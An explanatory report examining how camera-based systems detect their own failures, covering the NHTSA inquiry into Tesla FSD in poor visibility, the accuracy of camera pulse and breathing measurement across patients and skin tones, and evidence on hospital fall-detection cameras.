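Suppose a detector misses one hazard in 1,000 and a self-check catches 90% of the detector's failures in testing. If that rate also holds on the road, one hazard in 10,000 is missed without warning. But if most failures on the road happen in a kind of haze that was rare in testing, and the check catches only 20% of failures overall, the figure is eight in 10,000. Engineers therefore need to test the check on the detector's actual failures, not only on images they have deliberately blurred or blocked.

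### After a warning

A warning helps only if someone or something can respond to it in time. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance what each warning should trigger. A vehicle's main options are to slow down, hand control to a person, or stop.

Slowing down is useful when the system can still detect objects but only at a shorter range. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within its detection distance D:

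v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

The table again uses a one-second delay (t) and braking at 7 metres per second squared (a).

| Detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 94 m | 108 km/h |
| 50 m | 73 km/h |
| 30 m | 53 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h |

The car must know how far it can detect things in the current conditions, which is harder than knowing that conditions are poor.

Handing control to the driver requires several seconds' warning. A driver who has been looking away takes about two seconds to respond, so a warning one second before impact leaves no time to brake. At 108 km/h, the car travels 60 metres in those two seconds and needs another 64 metres to stop, so the warning must come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

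Stopping is the last resort for a driverless car, because nobody is there to take over. If it stops in its lane in fog, it becomes an obstacle for others. To pull over, it needs to see the roadside, so it may have to rely on its other cameras, another kind of sensor or a stored map. Failure is simpler to handle on a ward, where the system can alert staff that it can't see the patient and someone goes to look. A pulse monitor can also withhold a reading, which engineers call abstention.

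### NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the longest-running public test of a driving system's check on its own vision. It concerns glare, fog, airborne dust and similar conditions that wipers, headlights or a change of exposure can't overcome.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The system is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and to warn the driver. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation system the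 next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 with four crashes. By the time it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and did not warn the driver in time.

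Tesla told the agency that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is the company's own estimate, and a crash could be affected without being prevented. The estimate also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six.

NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis the same day. The opening document for that stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents. NHTSA says its concern extends to both the original and updated versions of the degradation system. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

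Nine crashes among millions of cars are evidence of how the system fails, but they can't show how often it does. Nobody outside Tesla knows how far those cars drove in fog or glare, and NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It requested the training data and error counts for two versions of the visibility check, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime may annoy fewer drivers, but a driver who is looking away is less likely to notice it.

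NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had led to more missed detections. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency announced on the same day that it had closed its inquiry into false, or "phantom", braking. Changes that reduced the false braking examined in that inquiry could have worsened the missed detections examined in this one.

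Tesla has said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, as the name suggests, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail lost in pixels already at their maximum or hidden by dust. NHTSA asked Tesla for its tests and for a list of the cars that have the feature.

The agency also quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to take over in fog before the system alerts them. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for intervening.

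Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, false braking and the details of each crash. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but in its documents up to August 2026 the agency raises concerns about a possible defect and does not conclude that one exists.

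### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar?

Tesla's critics say the crashes show the danger of relying on one kind of sensor. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that Tesla dropped radar against the advice of its engineers, who had warned that cameras alone would be vulnerable. One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA described it as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asked for the tests and messages behind it. The title suggests that radar helped, but the document's contents are not public.

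Using several types of sensor can help because different conditions degrade them. A camera depends on light from the scene, so both darkness and glare degrade its images. Lidar supplies its own light and works in the dark, but fog and dust scatter its pulses. Automotive radar has coarse resolution, but its waves pass through fog with little loss because they are about 4 millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets.

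If a camera misses 10% of obstacles in fog and radar misses 20%, and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same obstacle only 2% of the time. However, if the car brakes whenever either sensor reports something, it will also respond to more false detections. Radar can also help detect that the camera is failing. If radar tracks a vehicle at 60 metres and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down while its software checks which.

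Musk cites such disagreement as a reason not to use radar. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article its Chinese publisher labels as AI-generated, he argues that conflicting readings confuse the system and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one sensor. The article adds that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some Model S and Model X cars and then abandoned it, saying that radar made the overall signal noisier.

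Sensor conflict is a real engineering problem. Suppose a camera places a car at 40 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar reports an object at 50 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. A standard method weights each reading by one over its squared error:

(40 ÷ 16 + 50 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 ÷ 16 + 1 ÷ 1) = 49.4 metres

The combined estimate is good if both sensors measured the same car, but it puts the car more than 9 metres too far away if the radar signal came from a sign behind it. Timing can cause similar errors. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, two sensors that record a tenth of a second apart will disagree by 3 metres.

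But the example also shows how a system can handle disagreement between sensors. If the camera's typical error were only 1 metre, a 10-metre disagreement would be about seven times the expected size, and the software could conclude that the sensors had detected two different objects. This depends on calibration, because the software gives too much weight to a sensor whose error is underestimated. An extra sensor could never make an ideal system worse, since the system could ignore it. Tesla's argument is therefore about the cost and difficulty of building good fusion software, not about a basic flaw in having more sensors.

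Musk may accept part of this. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of Electrek's reporting, says he admitted in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with vision would beat vision alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. Hardware has since become cheaper. According to 试驾备忘录, lidar now costs a few thousand yuan, and Chinese carmakers fit it to cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

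Tesla's record is not good evidence that removing radar solved the problem of ambiguity. Some of its data in the phantom-braking inquiry suggested otherwise, and FSD still missed vehicles ahead in glare and dust after the switch to cameras alone.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested lidar and camera detectors separately, without fusing the sensors. The lidar detector was more accurate on ordinary recordings, with an mAP of 0.55 compared with 0.38 for the camera detector. But corrupted data raised the lidar detector's calibration error by 7 points and the camera detector's by 4.5, so designers can't assume that lidar will stay trustworthy when a camera does not. The two increases are only roughly comparable because the corruptions differed between the sensors.

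The camera results from Mahin and colleagues suggest that another sensor would help more at night, when lidar works normally, than in fog. But the fog in their images may have been thinner than the fog in the Tesla crashes.

Extra sensors also fail to help when the software handles their readings badly, as in the Tempe crash, where Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar. And if a car brakes only when its camera and radar agree, one blinded sensor can prevent braking even when the other detects an obstacle.

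None of these cases shows how much radar would help a Tesla in fog. The best test would compare the same car in the same conditions with radar on and off. Tesla may already have similar data. NHTSA asked the company how far away its system could detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, for each sensor design since 2020. Some of those designs used radar, so the answers could show how much range in fog was lost when Tesla removed it.

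## How accurately do cameras measure pulse and breathing, and for whom?

When a healthy person sits still in good light, a camera can usually measure their pulse to within a few beats per minute (bpm). Errors are much larger when patients move, have an irregular heartbeat or lie in a dim room. Few studies have tested the patients for whom an error would matter most.

### From video to a rate

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin briefly reflects slightly less of it. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) estimates pulse rate from these changes. *Lighting effects on optimal facial regions for remote heart rate measurement* (Li, Elgendi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. The software finds the face and tracks 468 points on it to follow the same patches of skin as the head moves. It then averages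 the red, green and blue values of the pixels in those patches.

Averaging across many pixels matters because the pulse signal is smaller than the noise in a single pixel. Suppose a heartbeat changes a brightness of 160 by 0.5%, or 0.8 levels, and each pixel has random noise of 2 levels. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 2 ÷ √10,000 = 0.02 levels, so the pulse signal is 40 times as large as the noise.

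The software next removes changes caused by lighting and movement, mainly by comparing colours. If a lamp brightens by 2%, red and green both rise by 2%, so their ratio stays the same, whereas a heartbeat that lowers green by 0.5% and red by 0.1% changes the ratio.

Finally, the software splits the signal into frequencies and picks the strongest one within a plausible range, which Li and colleagues set at 39 to 240 bpm:

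pulse rate = 60 × strongest frequency in hertz

A peak at 1.2 hertz gives a pulse of 72 beats a minute. The signal for breathing is usually chest movement, and a peak at 0.25 hertz gives 15 breaths a minute.

Longer recordings make the peak easier to locate. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* (Finotti, Di Lernia and Tsakiris, 2026) compared a webcam with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The average error fell from 3.4 bpm in 10-second videos to 0.8 bpm in 100-second ones. But the patient must stay still for longer, and the average over a longer recording can hide a brief change in heart rate.

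### How a failed measurement can look normal

Unless the software checks signal quality, it always produces a number, because some frequency is always the strongest. If a patient turns away and the software keeps averaging a patch of pillow, the signal is only noise. If the software accepts 42 to 180 bpm and every rate in that range is equally likely, it has a 29% chance of reporting a rate between 60 and 100 bpm, which is normal for an adult at rest.

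Rhythmic movement can be more misleading because it produces a strong, steady peak. If a patient with a pulse of 130 rocks back and forth 80 times a minute, each movement changes the angle of the face to the light, which can affect brightness far more than the pulse does. Comparing colours removes only part of this effect, especially if the skin is shiny or a television casts coloured light on it, so the display may show a steady pulse of 80.

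A moving blanket or a visitor can cause the same error in a breathing rate. Even a correct count of chest movements doesn't always show that a person is getting air, because the chest may keep moving when the airway is fully blocked.

Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, reports that standard methods fail by picking the wrong peak, and proposes two corrections. One uses signals that cannot contain a pulse, such as the brightness of the background or the number of skin pixels. If those signals vary most strongly 80 times a minute, the method halves the strength of any pulse peak at 80. The other assumes that heart rate changes gradually, so the method is less likely to report sudden jumps. In 10-second windows from five public datasets, the average error was 5.1 beats per minute with both corrections, 5.8 without the first and 6.2 without the second.

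The first correction weakens the true peak if the patient's pulse is 80 bpm while they rock 80 times a minute. When Mishra also added smaller regions of the face, the flickering edges of the detected skin area produced steady rhythms that scored well as a pulse, and the average error rose by about 2 bpm.

### The first authorised product

In 2021, Oxehealth Vital Signs became the first product of this kind authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It makes spot checks with a fixed near-infrared camera in a single-occupancy room and does not monitor continuously. Innolitics' *Oxehealth Vital Signs* (2021) reproduces the FDA's summary of the main study, which compared the camera with a contact monitor in 60 patients aged 18 to 81.

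| | Pulse | Breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square difference, per minute | 1.81 beats | 1.17 breaths |
| Study objective | Under 3 beats | Under 2 breaths |
| Eligible attempts that displayed a reading | 58% | 73% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 51–65% | 68–79% |

To calculate the root mean square difference, researchers square each difference between the two devices' readings, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but the result can still be low when one reading is far off. For example, if 99 readings are perfect and one is wrong by 18 bpm, the root mean square difference is 1.8 bpm.

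An attempt counted only if the patient was still and, for pulse, had skin visible to the camera. Even then, the device displayed no pulse in 42% of attempts, so the accuracy figure describes only the other 58%. The study was meant as a worst case, because it took readings at fixed times whatever the patient was doing. Readings may be available more often in practice, since users outside the United States reported using the device mostly on patients who were resting, sleeping or dying.

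Staff can also retry a failed reading. If attempts were independent, two would produce at least one pulse reading 82% of the time. But failed readings, like a detector's misses, are probably correlated, so the true figure is likely lower.

### Why accuracy depends on availability

Withholding poor readings (abstention) lowers the measured error because it removes the worst readings from the calculation. Mishra showed this by ranking 14,083 ten-second windows by confidence and withholding the least confident. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from Mishra's figures and count a reading as correct if it is within 5 bpm of the reference.

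| Windows reported | Average error | Right reading | Wrong reading | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.06 bpm | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Most confident 80% | 2.33 bpm | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Most confident 50% | 1.43 bpm | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |

The last row has the lowest average error, but there is no reading half the time. Two products can be compared only if their makers report both the average error and how often there is no reading, measured under the same conditions.

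A missing reading is usually safer than a wrong one during a spot check, because a nurse can notice the gap and take the pulse by hand. It is less safe if staff assume it means the patient's condition hasn't changed. Patients who become restless as they deteriorate may move too much for the camera to measure their pulse or breathing, so readings can be missing when they are most needed.

### Patients with fast or irregular hearts

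A fast pulse can be an early sign of infection or bleeding, but the Oxehealth study included nobody with an elevated pulse, and the product's label warns that accuracy may fall above 110 bpm. The label also says the device should not be used in critical care or by patients with known arrhythmias, but that restriction doesn't cover patients whose arrhythmia is undiagnosed.

Cramer, van Esch and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit*, tested a different system on such patients. They filmed 35 people in a Dutch hospital for 684 hours, about 67% of which were usable. They excluded periods when the patient was out of view, the camera was off or the room was too dark.

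The camera's pulse reading was within 5 bpm of the reference in 82% of one-minute windows, but the limits of agreement (the range expected to contain 95% of differences) ran from −33.6 to +37.7 bpm. This could happen if most readings were nearly right and the rest were very wrong, as would be expected if the software sometimes picked the wrong peak.

Cramer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which pulse errors of more than 5 bpm or 10% were more likely. The table gives the odds of such an error for patients with each condition, relative to those for patients without it.

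| Condition | Odds of a pulse error |
|---|---|
| Heart rate above 100 bpm | 1.8 times |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2.2 times |
| Higher doses of norepinephrine | 2.6 times |
| Substantial movement | 2.8 times |

In atrial fibrillation, the time between beats varies irregularly, so the pulse signal spreads over many frequencies instead of forming one clear peak. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, so it probably weakens the signal in the skin.

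Breathing readings were less accurate, with only 64% within 3 breaths a minute of the reference. In 3.4% of windows, the camera missed an abnormally slow or fast rate, and in another 5.9% it confused opposite extremes, such as very slow and very fast breathing. These figures are hard to reconcile with Cramer and colleagues' statement that the system consistently detected clinically relevant abnormalities.

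### Phones and webcams

Recent tests of phones and webcams mostly involved healthy volunteers who sat still. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* (Pstras, Okupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results. It used a phone placed in front of a ring lamp that lit each face at about 1,700 lux, several times as bright as a typical office. *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting* (Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues, 2026) tested two phones and a webcam on hospital staff and on patients' friends and relatives, not on patients.

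Two other studies used webcams in setups designed for online psychology experiments: *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings* (Woelk, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2026) and *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* (Moffatt, Tünte and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | People | Pulse error | Data lost or excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
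| Pstras and colleagues | 35 | At most 1 bpm over one minute | 3 people with noisy ECGs |
| Padaki and colleagues | 111 | 96% of readings within 3 bpm | 17% of attempts, which gave no reading |
| Woelk and colleagues | 77 | Limits of agreement −5.4 to +6.3 bpm | 20 people with poor ECGs, 6 with missing or wrong data |
| Finotti and colleagues | 18 | Limits of agreement −7.4 to +4.4 bpm | 1 of 180 videos |
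| Moffatt and colleagues, laboratory | 41 | 7.5 bpm too low on average | No videos |
| Moffatt and colleagues, online | 149 | Not measured | 37% of videos |

Attempts that gave no reading count against the camera, but those excluded for a poor ECG do not, because the fault is in the reference. When the attempts without a reading are included, only 80% of attempts in Padaki and colleagues' study produced a pulse within 3 bpm, and 84% produced a breathing rate within 2 breaths a minute. In Moffatt and colleagues' online experiment, the software found no pulse in 15% of videos, and another 22% had too low a frame rate. Finotti and colleagues avoided some failures by rescheduling sessions when daylight was too dim, which a hospital can't do.

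In the laboratory, Moffatt and colleagues found the largest errors in people with high heart rates. The camera underestimated heart rate by an average of 12.1 bpm in people above the group's median of 88 bpm, but by only 2.7 bpm in the rest. Finotti and colleagues used a similar algorithm and found an average error of 1.5 bpm, which hardly depended on heart rate. The underestimate is therefore not inevitable, but accuracy in one setup does not guarantee accuracy in another.

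Trained neural networks are especially sensitive to such changes. According to Mishra, published networks have errors below 1 bpm on new videos from the dataset they trained on, but between 0.9 and 17 bpm on other datasets. Mishra's own method involves no training, yet its error was 1.1 bpm on one set of laboratory recordings and 8.4 bpm on handheld phone videos of patients with heart disease.

### Light and movement

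Li and colleagues tested how brightness affects pulse readings by recording 15 people in a dark room with an adjustable lamp. At 6.3 lux, very dim light, only 2 of 15 regions of the face had a median error below 10 bpm. At 25 lux and above, the best regions had errors below 5 bpm. These were the cheeks, the bridge of the nose and the area between the eyebrows, where the skin is thin or rich in small blood vessels. When the software combined the five best regions, about 97% of one-minute readings were within 5 bpm of the true pulse.

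On a second dataset, the best combination of regions achieved only about 47%. Its 33 participants were filmed under several kinds of light, and in some videos they turned their heads, talked and walked. They also had darker skin than most people in the first dataset, so movement alone does not explain the drop.

Near-infrared cameras such as Oxehealth's can work in dim rooms because they supply their own invisible light. But blood absorbs infrared differently from green light, so results from phones and webcams do not apply to infrared systems, or vice versa.

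### Skin tone

Melanin, the pigment that makes skin darker, lies above the blood vessels and absorbs light as it enters and leaves the skin, so less of the light that reaches the camera has passed through blood. In the earlier example, if darker skin reduced the change per heartbeat from 0.8 to 0.2 brightness levels and the noise stayed the same, the pulse would be 10 times as large as the noise instead of 40. Halving the room light as well would compound the loss, reducing the ratio to about 5.

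*Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System* explains that melanin also absorbs green light more than red or infrared. The study used sensors worn on the arm, and heart rates measured with green light had larger errors on medium and dark skin than on light skin.

Researchers have a good understanding of why skin tone affects camera readings, but not of how large the effect is. Most studies classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (very fair) to type VI (very dark), and many include few or no people at the dark end.

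| Study | Skin types | What it shows about darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | All 35 patients were types I–II | Nothing |
| Moffatt and colleagues, online | Invited only white participants | Nothing |
| Mishra | One person each of types III and IV had labels | Errors of 5.5 and 10.2 bpm, but two people cannot show a trend |
| Padaki and colleagues | 54 of 111 were types V–VI | Good accuracy overall, with no breakdown by skin type |

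Moffatt and colleagues excluded people with darker skin because earlier research had found that measurements were significantly less accurate for this group. That was reasonable for a psychology experiment, but their online results therefore don't show how accurate the measurements are for the people most likely to get a poor reading.

Some studies find little difference between skin tones. *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026), which estimates breathing from video, found larger errors for skin types II and VI than for the types between them. With the best training data, the average error for type VI was 2.9 breaths a minute. The method was designed to handle different skin tones, so ordinary software may not do as well.

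Evidence from contact sensors is also mixed. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026) found no significant effect of skin tone on most measures of wearables' accuracy, but only two participants had type V skin and none had type VI. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, note that earlier studies disagreed and that none measured melanin directly.

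The Oxehealth study recruited at least six people in each of three skin-tone groups. If the device failed badly for one in five people with the darkest skin, there would be a 26% chance (0.8^6) that a group of six included no one it failed for. The FDA (2025) cleared a newer version, for which a study of 30 people found acceptable accuracy in every skin-tone group, but the published summary gives no availability figures.

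That omission matters because if software withholds readings when the signal is weak, the readings it does show may be equally accurate for everyone, while people with darker skin get fewer of them. A fair comparison therefore needs both the accuracy of the readings and how often the software gives one, for each skin type.

### Personal baselines

Normal pulse varies widely between people. An alert fixed at 110 bpm would miss a rise from 55 to 85, but a system that has learned the person's usual resting rate could detect it. Changes over years can also matter. Pstras and colleagues cite research in which each 10-bpm rise in resting heart rate over six years was associated with a 33% higher risk of death.

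Averaging repeated measurements of one person also reduces random error. When Woelk and colleagues averaged each participant's recordings, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.20 bpm. A constant error cancels out when the system measures only changes. If a camera always reads 5 bpm too low, it will show a rise from 65 to 85 bpm as a rise from 60 to 80, which is still 20 bpm.

An error that grows with heart rate does not cancel out when a reading is compared with the person's own baseline. If one person's readings followed the pattern that Moffatt and colleagues found across their group, a resting rate of 75 bpm would appear as about 72, and a rate of 100 as about 88. The system would measure a rise of 16 bpm instead of 25, so an alert set at 20 bpm above the baseline would not sound.

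A baseline can also adapt to an illness. Suppose the system updates it every day:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's resting pulse

If the patient's pulse rises by 1 bpm a day, it never gets more than 10 bpm above the moving baseline. An alert set at 15 bpm above that baseline would not go off even after a month, when the pulse had risen by 30 bpm. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but can become outdated. If a new drug lowers a patient's resting pulse from 75 to 55 bpm, an alert set at 20 bpm above the old baseline will not go off when the pulse later rises to 85. A baseline measured during a fever causes a similar problem because it is too high.

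Changes in equipment can look like changes in health. If a new camera reads 7 bpm lower than the old one, a steady pulse seems to fall, and a real rise of 7 bpm doesn't show. A new lamp or bed position could have a similar effect. After any such change, staff can take a contact measurement and start a new baseline if it disagrees with the camera reading.

Missing readings can also distort a trend. The newer Oxehealth version can show trends over 24 hours, but it measures only patients who are still. If a patient has a pulse of 60 while asleep and 100 while restless, a trend made mostly of sleeping readings looks healthy.

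Innolitics' *PanopticAI Vital Signs (1.6.1-22)* (2026) includes the FDA's summary for a phone and tablet app, which notes that the app may be useful for following trends but warns against relying on it for diagnosis or treatment. None of the validation studies above tested whether a camera-based personal baseline detects illness earlier than ordinary checks do.

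## Do cameras that detect falls keep patients safer?

Bedside cameras that detect falls can probably bring help sooner to a patient who has already fallen. The evidence that they reduce falls is much weaker. Critics also say that cameras on British mental health wards have given staff a reason to check on patients less often.

### From a skeleton to an alert

Fall detectors like the one on the Korean cancer ward reduce each person to a skeleton of joints and work out the posture from it. One simple measure is the angle of the trunk. Suppose that in the image from a wall camera, a patient's shoulders are 50 pixels above the hips and 5 pixels to one side. The trunk then leans away from the vertical by

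arctan(5 ÷ 50) ≈ 6°

and the patient is upright. If the shoulders are 5 pixels above the hips and 50 to one side, the angle is 84° and the patient is lying down.

The angle of the body can't distinguish a patient on the floor from one in bed, so the software must also know where the bed is. It can use speed too, since hips that drop 70 centimetres in half a second suggest a fall, while the same drop over two seconds suggests sitting down. The US company SafelyYou, whose cameras watch people with dementia, ignores speed and counts it as a fall when any body part other than the feet is on the floor. That rule can catch slow falls, but it also flags a resident who kneels to look for something.

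Ordinary bedroom objects interfere with these steps. A blanket hides the hips and knees, so the software must estimate their positions or leave them out. A bed or armchair can hide a patient who falls behind it. When staff on the Korean ward close the curtains for a procedure, the system switches to a privacy mode that blurs the video further. Lee and colleagues do not report how well it detects falls in that mode.

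Other people cause different errors. A nurse who leans over a bed can trigger an alert, because bending at the waist is one of the four postures that do so on that ward. If two people stand close together, the software may join one person's shoulders to the other's hips and compute a posture that neither has.

The Korean system tells patients apart by their beds, so it may also attribute a fall to the wrong person if a patient collapses beside a neighbour's bed. This error matters little when the alert opens a video of the whole room, but in a system with separate settings for each patient, it could silence an alert for someone at high risk.

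### Staged falls and real falls

Published fall detectors are often more than 90% accurate, and some approach 100%. Lee and colleagues warn that these results come largely from laboratory recordings, and that accuracy may be lower on a ward, where patients can be hidden from view, are at varying distances from the camera and behave in varied ways. They don't estimate how much lower it would be.

The test of the Korean system has a similar weakness. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association found that the system detected 99.7% of falls in a set of fall images and raised the alert about a hundredth of a second after detection. The results did not include specificity, the share of harmless scenes that a system correctly ignores. A detector that called every image a fall would score 100% on fall images. The later ward study does not report how many of the real falls set off an alert.

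Recordings from care homes show one way in which real falls may differ from staged ones. Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, reviewed SafelyYou's videos of residents with dementia. Of 272 falls, 93 (34%) were slow, intentional descents with a safe landing. If a detector trained on actors' abrupt falls found 99% of abrupt falls but only half of the slow ones, it would find

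0.66 × 99% + 0.34 × 50% ≈ 82%

of all falls. The slow ones still matter, because these residents could rarely get up by themselves. In 247 of 253 timed falls, the person could not stand up alone. Almost two thirds of the falls in private rooms also happened between 8 pm and 8 am, so a detector tested only in good light has not been tested in the conditions where it is most needed.

### The Korean cohort study

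Lee and colleagues compared admissions to the cancer ward in 2020 and 2021, before the hospital installed the system, with admissions in 2023 and 2024. They left out 2022 because staff were still learning to use the system. They matched each monitored admission to an earlier one by age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay, and counted only falls in patients' rooms.

| | Before | With the system |
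|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 3,002 | 3,002 |
| Falls | 20 | 17 |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | 1.286 | 1.017 |
| Falls that caused injury | 4 | 6 |
| Injuries per 1,000 patient-days | 0.257 | 0.359 |
| Admissions with a high fall-risk score | 36 | 140 |
| Admissions with no risk score | 828 | 506 |

The fall rate was 21% lower with the system, but the difference was not statistically significant. The odds of a fall were 0.82 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a 55% decrease in the odds to a 62% increase. The difference in injuries was not significant either.

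More of the monitored patients were at high risk, which could have hidden a benefit. But when the researchers adjusted for risk score and body mass index, the odds ratio rose to 1.48 (0.65 to 3.60), which points towards more falls. That estimate deserves little weight because risk scores were missing for 1,334 admissions, including 13 of the 37 in which a patient fell.

The study was too small to settle the question. If the system prevented one fall in five, a study with about 20 falls in the earlier group would have only about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. Even if the system halved falls, the chance would be a little over 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction, the researchers would have needed about 350 falls in the earlier group. Collecting enough falls was harder because the ward generally did not admit patients with substantial cognitive impairment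 or limited mobility, who fall more often.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the camera's effect from that of other changes. The earlier period was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital restricted visits and moved infected patients to other wards. Reporting may have changed too. The falls were counted from staff incident reports, and a camera can reveal falls that would otherwise go unnoticed, so a system that prevented some falls could still leave the recorded number unchanged. GeomexSoft, which makes the system, is listed among the authors' affiliations, but a commercial interest is unlikely to explain a null result.

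Another, simpler reason to expect little effect on the number of falls is that the alerts come late. Of the four postures that trigger an alert, lying and sitting on the floor normally come after a fall, while squatting and bending may come before one, but only by seconds. Balaguera, Wise and colleagues (2017), in *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls*, tested a pressure-sensing pad under the bedsheet that alerted nurses' phones when a patient began to leave the bed. Nurses took 46 seconds on average to reset the alert. A patient who gets from lying to standing in ten seconds would have been on their feet for over half a minute by then.

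To prevent falls, a system has to recognise risky behaviour early. Some hospitals employ "virtual sitters", people who each watch 12 to 15 patients by video and can speak to them through a loudspeaker. Lee and colleagues cite several studies of sitters and of systems that give earlier warnings:

- Hogan Quigley and colleagues (2022) reported 14% fewer falls with sitters.
- Ergai and colleagues (2024) found 39% fewer falls with injury, but no change in the total number of falls.
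- Tyransky and colleagues (2025) reported 59% fewer falls when software also showed sitters changes in a patient's centre of gravity.
- Gervasi and colleagues (2025) reported fewer falls with automatic alerts for attempts to leave the bed, long stays in the toilet and exits from the room.

The hospitals and methods differ too much for the percentages to show which approach is best. But the percentages suggest that the timing of the alert matters at least as much as how accurately the software recognises a person on the floor.

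### Time on the floor

A detector that prevents no falls can still shorten the time a person spends on the floor after one. Lying there for a long time can cause dehydration, pressure sores and kidney failure, and Bayen and colleagues cite research in which it nearly doubled the risk of death in older people. The Korean study had no data on how quickly nurses responded, so it could not have detected this benefit.

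Bayen and colleagues studied fall-detecting cameras in six Californian memory-care facilities between November 2017 and August 2018. Of the 193 residents, 66 took part, and their average age was 87. The cameras recorded their bedrooms throughout the study. Staff did not regularly see the videos at first, then reviewed them every week, and finally got a phone call as soon as the software detected a fall.

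| | Baseline (2 months) | Weekly review (4 months) | Immediate alerts (4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls timed | 26 | 86 | 141 |
| Average time until help came | 35.3 min | 15.9 min | 7.0 min |
| Median time until help came | 7.6 min | 2.4 min | 2.8 min |
| Average time on the floor | 43.2 min | 22.9 min | 13.6 min |
| Median time on the floor | 23.3 min | 11.5 min | 9.3 min |

At baseline, 8 of 26 residents who fell (31%) lay on the floor for more than an hour. With immediate alerts, none of 141 did. The baseline sample is small, but its rate is plausible, since an earlier British study of people over 90 found that about 30% of those who fell were on the floor for that long.

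However, about two thirds of the improvement in both averages came before the immediate alerts began. The median time until help came did not improve when staff started to get phone calls. Weekly review may have led staff to make more rounds at night, or they may have responded faster because they knew the camera recorded their response times. The alerts probably helped most with the rare very long waits, which affect an average far more than a median.

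The study had no control group and did not randomise anyone, so it can't separate these explanations. SafelyYou's own software also measured the outcome. Timing started when the software detected a fall, so the study did not count falls that the software missed, which could have led to the longest waits. At least one author was affiliated with SafelyYou. Bayen and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare homes with and without the system.

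### How many alarms are real?

Neither study reports how many false alarms staff received. Suppose the Korean system raised one a day for each patient and detected every fall. At the earlier rate of 1.286 falls per 1,000 patient-days, the share of alarms that were real would be

1.286 ÷ (1,000 + 1.286) ≈ 1 in 780

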